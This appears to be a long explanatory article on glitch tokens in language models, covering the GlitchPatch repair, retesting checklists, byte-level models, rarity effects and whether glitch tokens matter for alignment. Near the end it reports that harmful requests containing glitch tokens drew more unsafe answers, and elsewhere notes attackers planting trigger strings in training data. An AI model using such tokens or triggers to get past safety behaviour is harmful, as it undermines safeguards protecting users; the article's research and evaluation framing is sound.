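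The share of glitch tokens that GlitchPatch fixed ranged from 80.5% in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.0% in Llama 3.1 70B. Across the ten models, the average share of the vocabulary that failed at least one test fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. Choosing a split for each token worked better than always splitting into single characters or bytes, which fixed only 48% to 54% of glitch tokens in three models, even with no limit on length.

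### How much the 85% proves

The result of zero broken tokens follows from the design. The test gives the model one vocabulary entry at a time, and normal entries aren't in the replacement table, so the model receives the same input before and after the repair and gives the same answer. Testing 1.58 million normal tokens this way can confirm that the software works as intended, but not whether a replacement affects the rest of a sentence.

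The questions that Tang and colleagues asked about ordinary words near a glitch token do test whether the repair causes harm in context. Of 1,500 answers, the repair changed six from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, which is better evidence that it does little harm.

The fix rate needs more caution, because GlitchPatch chooses its splits with the same kinds of test that define a glitch token. The final tests do use new wording, which screens out splits that work only with the wording used to choose them. In Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch stored replacements for 89.2% of glitch tokens, and 87.5% of all glitch tokens passed the final tests, so about 98% of the stored replacements worked with the new wording. But the tests cover only repeating, spelling and counting, and smaller pieces may make spelling easier without helping the model identify what the string refers to.

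When Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that had failed repetition, GlitchPatch still fixed an average of 82.2%, so improved spelling and counting can't account for most of the result. But on the separate tasks with names, sentences and code, accuracy after the repair was only 67.8%. Passing the three tests therefore doesn't mean a token works normally in use.

The most independent evidence comes from a measurement that involves none of these tasks. Tang and colleagues had another model write passages containing glitch tokens, then measured how well each repaired model predicted the 32 tokens after the string. The prediction loss fell by an average of 3.8%. Those 32 tokens were identical before and after the repair, so a different token count can't explain the drop. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the new split gives the model more useful information about the text. Giving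 normal tokens a new split in the same passages would show how much of the improvement is specific to glitch tokens.

The tokens that GlitchPatch didn't fix also show its limits. In Qwen3.8-27B, they made up 12.5% of all glitch tokens:

- 5.0% had no usable alternative split, mostly because they were single bytes or other short units.
- 5.6% had a best split whose utility was too low.
- 1.7% had a stored replacement that failed the final tests.
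- About 0.2% failed all 12 original prompts or failed the last check before storage.

Lowering the utility threshold to zero would raise the share of tokens fixed to 90.2%, but would also allow splits that are more likely to break something. Tokens without an alternative split need another kind of repair. GlitchEdit could change their embeddings, but that is risky for a byte token because the same byte may occur in many different characters.

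GlitchPatch also repairs only the input, so it may not help if the model has trouble writing a token. The model may also write the faulty token in its own reply, and the token's number would then enter the context without passing through the table. This could matter for a coding model that uses the token to name a function and then calls that function a few lines later.

Finally, the table works only for one tokenizer and one set of weights. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B share a tokenizer, but a split that helps one may not help the other. Tang and colleagues say the table must be rebuilt after any change to the weights, including fine-tuning. This took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours for the models they tested.

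### What to retest

An evaluator can use the same checks for any of these repairs. They should choose the test set and pass marks before the repair, so that the result can't influence the choice.

- **Confirm that the repair is active.** Record the token numbers that enter the model. For GlitchPatch, also check that the new tokens decode to exactly the same bytes.
- **Use unfamiliar tasks.** Repeat the original failures with wordings that the repair method never used. Then try the string in the product's real work, such as editing code or looking up a record.
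- **Include related normal strings.** A test of "rastructure" should also cover "Infrastructure", other words that contain the fragment, and the same string with a leading space.
- **Test combinations.** Put the string next to punctuation, in the middle of a sentence and beside another repaired token.
- **Make the model write the string.** Ask it to use the string several times in one reply, then refer to it later in the conversation.
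- **Compare with an arbitrary split.** If a randomly chosen split works as well as the repair, the careful search has added nothing.
- **Count losses as well as gains.** Report how many normal strings the repair broke, not only the net change.
- **Repeat the tests after every update.** A new checkpoint, tokenizer or chat format can make old results invalid.

An evaluator needs to test more normal tokens when a repair damages fewer of them. GlitchEdit broke about 0.012% of them in Tang and colleagues' comparison, so an evaluator would need to test about 25,000 randomly chosen normal tokens to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that broke. For GlitchCleaner, which broke about 0.045%, the number is about 6,600. Testing the whole vocabulary is therefore worthwhile for a repair that changes the model itself.

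### Models that read bytes

Developers could avoid long under-trained tokens by training a model to read bytes. Its vocabulary would need only 256 entries for text, plus a few control markers. The model would read the username " SolidGoldMagikarp" as 18 common bytes, and no leftover fragment could have its own badly trained embedding.

The main drawback is longer input. *MUTANT* measured the average number of bytes per token in different kinds of text. Based on its figures for Gemma 3's tokenizer, input would grow by the following amounts for a model that reads one byte at a time.

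| Text | Bytes per token | Increase in positions | Increase in pairs of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.33 | 2.3 times | 5 times |
| English | 4.36 | 4.4 times | 19 times |
| Hindi | 9.16 | 9.2 times | 84 times |
| Tamil | 9.60 | 9.6 times | 92 times |

Much of a model's computation grows with the number of positions. Standard attention compares pairs of positions, so its computation grows with the square of that number. This affects Hindi and Tamil more than English, partly because each of their characters takes three bytes. Some byte-level designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes into longer units inside the model. The table's estimates apply only to designs without such grouping, and they don't account for the much smaller embedding tables.

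The poor results from splitting glitch tokens into single characters or bytes don't predict how well a byte-level model would work. Tang and colleagues tested models trained on longer tokens, so single bytes were unusual input for those models, whereas a model trained only on bytes would receive every word as bytes.

A model that reads bytes would still have the 13 untrained entries for byte values that valid UTF-8 never uses. These bytes can appear in a damaged file, though ordinary typing can't produce them. An evaluator could test all 256 values in a few minutes.

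A byte-level model could still have the other rare-string failures, because they don't depend on a large vocabulary. A new product name would still be a rare sequence, although the model could use its spelling. A word in a language with little training text would be unfamiliar even if its bytes were common. If the model used standard attention, a long run of one repeated byte could still resemble the start of a text. A message of three dashes would still be rare in conversations, and an attacker could still plant a trigger string in the training data. An evaluator could therefore skip most of the vocabulary audit and spend the time on unusual sequences and contexts.

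## What the failures show about generalisation

A byte-level model can use what it has learned about letters to process a name that wasn't in its training data. This doesn't work for a model that receives the name as a single token, even if it spells other words well, because its input doesn't include the letters.

### Rows that share nothing

The narrow lesson is that, in the input embedding table, what a model learns from reading one token changes only that token's row. But all tokens pass through the same attention and MLP weights, so training on one sentence can improve how the model reads another.

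A model can't learn how a token is spelled if the token never occurs in its training text. Suppose the tokenizer has single tokens for two usernames, "jomu" and "vank", and neither token occurs in that text. Swapping their ID numbers in the tokenizer before training would change neither the training batches nor the finished model. The model therefore contains no information about which number stands for which name. When a user asks it to spell "jomu", it can only guess, and more layers or more training on text without these tokens wouldn't help.

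The argument applies fully only to tokens that never occur in training. A token that occurs a few times has a row with some meaning, which is probably why DeepSeek V3 replaced the Cebuano word for "moderate" with "temperature".

The shared weights also explain why re-splitting works so often. When the same text is split into well-trained tokens, the model can apply skills it already has, though re-splitting can't supply a fact it never learned. Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of glitch tokens this way. In Qwen3.8-27B, most repairs didn't depend on trying several splits. They fixed 87.5% of glitch tokens when they allowed eight splits per token, and 71.8% when they allowed only the top-ranked split, chosen mainly by tests of its pieces. For most glitch tokens, the model could already copy, spell and count the string but couldn't do so from the token's own row.

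### Rare facts

Glitch tokens are not necessarily the extreme case of a general rule that models get worse as their material gets rarer. The best early evidence for such a rule comes from factual questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched 2.1 TB of training text for documents relevant to each question. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

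BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training text contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. These document counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 documents that researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

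To check whether questions about obscure facts are harder for people too, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people who answered a similar set of questions with the relevant article in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

The researchers then tested the cause directly. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document from a training set, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. Compared with a model trained on the full set, it was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion removed about 30% of the text, so the model trained on the reduced set also trained for fewer steps, which may explain a little of the difference.

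Models therefore fail on rare facts and glitch tokens for different reasons. Writing "Dante" as different tokens won't help a model say where he was born if it never learned this. Kandpal and colleagues' tests did show improvement with retrieval, in which a search system finds a relevant document and adds it to the prompt.

### Rare answers, tasks and inputs

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, proposed that rarity affects models even on tasks that need no facts. Their starting point was that developers train language models mainly to predict text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to two factors:

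P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. On a task with exactly one right answer, the first factor alone should determine the output. But models estimate that factor imperfectly, so the second can change the answer.

GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when decoding a message in a simple cipher. The correct answer said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose that its reading of the cipher favoured "chanted" by 20 to 1, while "changed" is 100 times as likely in such a sentence. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If GPT-4 had been better at the cipher and favoured "chanted" by 10,000 to 1, the odds would have been 100 to 1 in favour of the right word. (These numbers are invented.)

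*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests from two models to five, on 11 tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results from the two papers.

| Task | What varies | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
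| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Write text in a cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

Rare tasks caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. One example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common online, and GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used them. On every other shift it got less than 3% right, although the procedure is the same. Its wrong answers were often famous quotations, including "To be or not to be". This resembles the way GPT-3 substituted other strings for glitch tokens, although at least one of those strings, " newcom", is not well known.

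The results for rare inputs are the most relevant to glitch tokens, and they count against a general rule that models do worse on rare inputs. In most of the tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the input's rarity, it made little or no difference to performance. The exception was giving a public figure's date of birth, which the model can't work out from the name and must have seen in training.

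A model can normally copy a string it has never seen. GPT-J, for example, copied all 100 of the nonsense strings that Rumbelow and Watkins gave it. But if the string is a single token that the model never saw in training, copying it depends on memory, as the birthday task does, because a model can learn what a token spells only by seeing it in training. Glitch tokens are severe because they disrupt this otherwise easy and general skill.

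Arithmetic is a less clear case. A model that had learned multiplication as a procedure should do equally well with common and rare numbers. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) tested this on GPT-J and two smaller models trained on the same 800 GB of text. It counted how often each whole number of up to six digits occurs in that text, then built problems from those numbers. McCoy and colleagues cite arithmetic as another task on which rare inputs have a large effect.

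Models showed a related pattern when asked to count the words in a list. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, the numbers people write most. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the answer was (rank correlation 0.84) than with how large it was (0.70).

### Models that reason before answering

All of these models answered directly. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers.

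The model had much less trouble with rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. The gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order.

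On the cipher, o1-preview was still less accurate when the answer was an unlikely sentence. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4. The newer model was far better overall, but the gap between the least and most likely sentences was no smaller.

These numbers are two years old, and current models probably do much better, partly because many of them can write and run a program, which McCoy and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy. But *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still illustrates the effect with GPT-4's cipher scores from 2023, and someone would have to rerun the tests on current models to find out how much of the effect remains. Recent work also tests commonsense reasoning about rarely mentioned people and things, as *CoLoTa* (2025) does, where earlier datasets had tested only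 recall. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that current evaluation practices hide failures on rare knowledge.

Reasoning seems to help less with rare tokens than with rare tasks. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, has the same anomalous tokens as V3, the model it came from. OpenAI's o4-mini was also worse at repeating the Chinese spam tokens than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. The OpenAI models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that reasoning makes the problem worse. But the result fits the thought experiment, because reasoning can't recover a spelling that the model's weights don't contain.

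### Whether larger models do better

By Tang and colleagues' definition, the larger model in a family has fewer glitch tokens (12.38% against 17.17% for Llama 3.1, and 13.75% against 18.42% for Gemma 4). The comparison comes out differently when the tokens are sorted by the tests they failed.

| Result | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Change | Gemma E4B | Gemma 31B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
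| Failed repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
| Passed repetition, failed spelling | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% | 11,688 | 7,820 | −33% |
| Failed only length | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |
| All glitch tokens | 22,026 | 15,878 | −28% | 48,287 | 36,045 | −25% |

Repetition, the most direct test of a badly trained row, improves least in both families. Spelling and counting account for 73% of the difference between the Llama models and 86% of the difference between the Gemma models.

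Repetition improves slowly with model size. The 70B model is 8.75 times as large as the 8B model and has 14% fewer repetition failures. If every increase of that size removed 14% of the remaining failures, halving them would take a model about 16,000 times as large as the 8B one. Two data points are too few for a forecast, but if this trend is even roughly right, increasing model size is an impractical way to fix these failures.

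The two models in each pair share a tokenizer, so differences between vocabularies can't explain the results. But the pairs can't isolate the effect of size, because the developers may also have trained or tuned the two models differently. They also can't show what happens to under-trained tokens in particular, since many of the tokens in these counts are probably well trained. Land and Bartolo's stricter test is better for studying under-trained tokens, and larger models didn't always do better on it. A proper experiment would train several sizes of model on identical text and compare them only on tokens that hardly occur in it.

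Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts improved steadily but slowly with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on such questions, roughly 5,700 times as many as the largest BLOOM model. The estimate assumes that developers change only size, so it doesn't describe what later models can do with better training or a search tool. They also doubted that collecting more text would help much, because largely the same facts were rare in five public collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

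A larger model may learn a rare fact better, because the fact appears in the training text. Size doesn't help with a token that never occurs there, because the token's embedding is longer but still untrained.

### Whether glitch tokens matter for alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. One view is that glitch tokens have little to do with it, because they are a tokenizer defect with a known cause. Alqahtani and colleagues attribute the behaviour of " SolidGoldMagikarp" to skewed training data and argue that developers should routinely audit embeddings and prune under-trained tokens. This supports the claim about the cause, but their paper is about tokenizers. The conclusion about alignment also requires the assumption that if a model never received a readable word, we can learn little about its aims or judgement from its reply.

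The strongest evidence for this view is that it predicts new cases. Land and Bartolo's ranking identified most of OLMo's failing tokens before anyone had prompted the model. Replacing the token numbers also removes most failures without changing the model.

But the explanation predicts only that a model will misread a token, not that GPT-3 would respond with "You're a jerk" or that " petertodd" would lead to stories about tyrants. A cleaner vocabulary also wouldn't have prevented every strange response, since Claude Opus 5 invented long documents in reply to three ordinary dashes.

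Some people who work on alignment draw the opposite conclusion, and they put more weight on the order of events. GPT-3 behaved sensibly on ordinary text, so its users had no reason to expect that a username would make it insult someone. The explanation came only afterwards, and it now seems so obvious that people can easily forget nobody expected the failure. Other inputs far from anything in training may produce behaviour just as strange and just as easy to explain afterwards. If a powerful system receives one of them in use, the explanation may come too late to prevent harm.

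The history partly supports this argument. Researchers had described the poor embeddings of rare tokens in 2019 and 2021, but apparently no one had worked out what a chat model would do with such a token. Rumbelow and Watkins could still call the failure "previously undocumented" in 2023.

McCoy and colleagues write that researchers should treat language models as "a distinct type of system", because tests designed for people can miss weaknesses that people don't have. They don't discuss glitch tokens or a model's aims, so their work supports only the part of the argument about testing.

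Inputs can be "outside the training distribution" in very different ways. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar is too crude, because it matters how far an input is from the training examples. It also matters in what direction the input differs. With a glitch token, one vector in the input is nearly meaningless and everything around it is normal. Alignment researchers worry more about a model that understands a new situation but pursues something its developers didn't intend. A model's failure to read a username is poor evidence about that risk, particularly since most rare inputs did little harm in McCoy and colleagues' tests.

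This reply seems right about a model's aims, but the argument about testing still holds, because people who had used GPT-3 for years were wrong about how it would respond to a few dozen strings and had no way of knowing they were wrong.

Tang and colleagues found that models gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests containing glitch tokens than to the same requests after the repair. To find out why, an evaluator could ask the model to describe each request before answering it. If the description is wrong, the unsafe answer probably results from another misreading. If the model describes the request correctly, recognises it as harmful and answers anyway, glitch tokens would matter more for alignment than the tokenizer explanation suggests.

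Byte-level models offer another test, since they have no long tokens to leave untrained. If people search one as thoroughly as they searched GPT-3 and find no short, harmless string that triggers bizarre replies, that would favour the view that the tokenizer caused the failures. Finding many such strings would favour the broader warning.

Researchers could also test the argument about hindsight by asking people who know the mechanism to write down, before anyone prompts a new model, which tokens will fail and what the replies will be like. Given Land and Bartolo's results, they would probably do well at predicting which tokens fail. If they could also predict the insults, the villains and the goddesses, there would be much less reason to expect surprises of the same kind.
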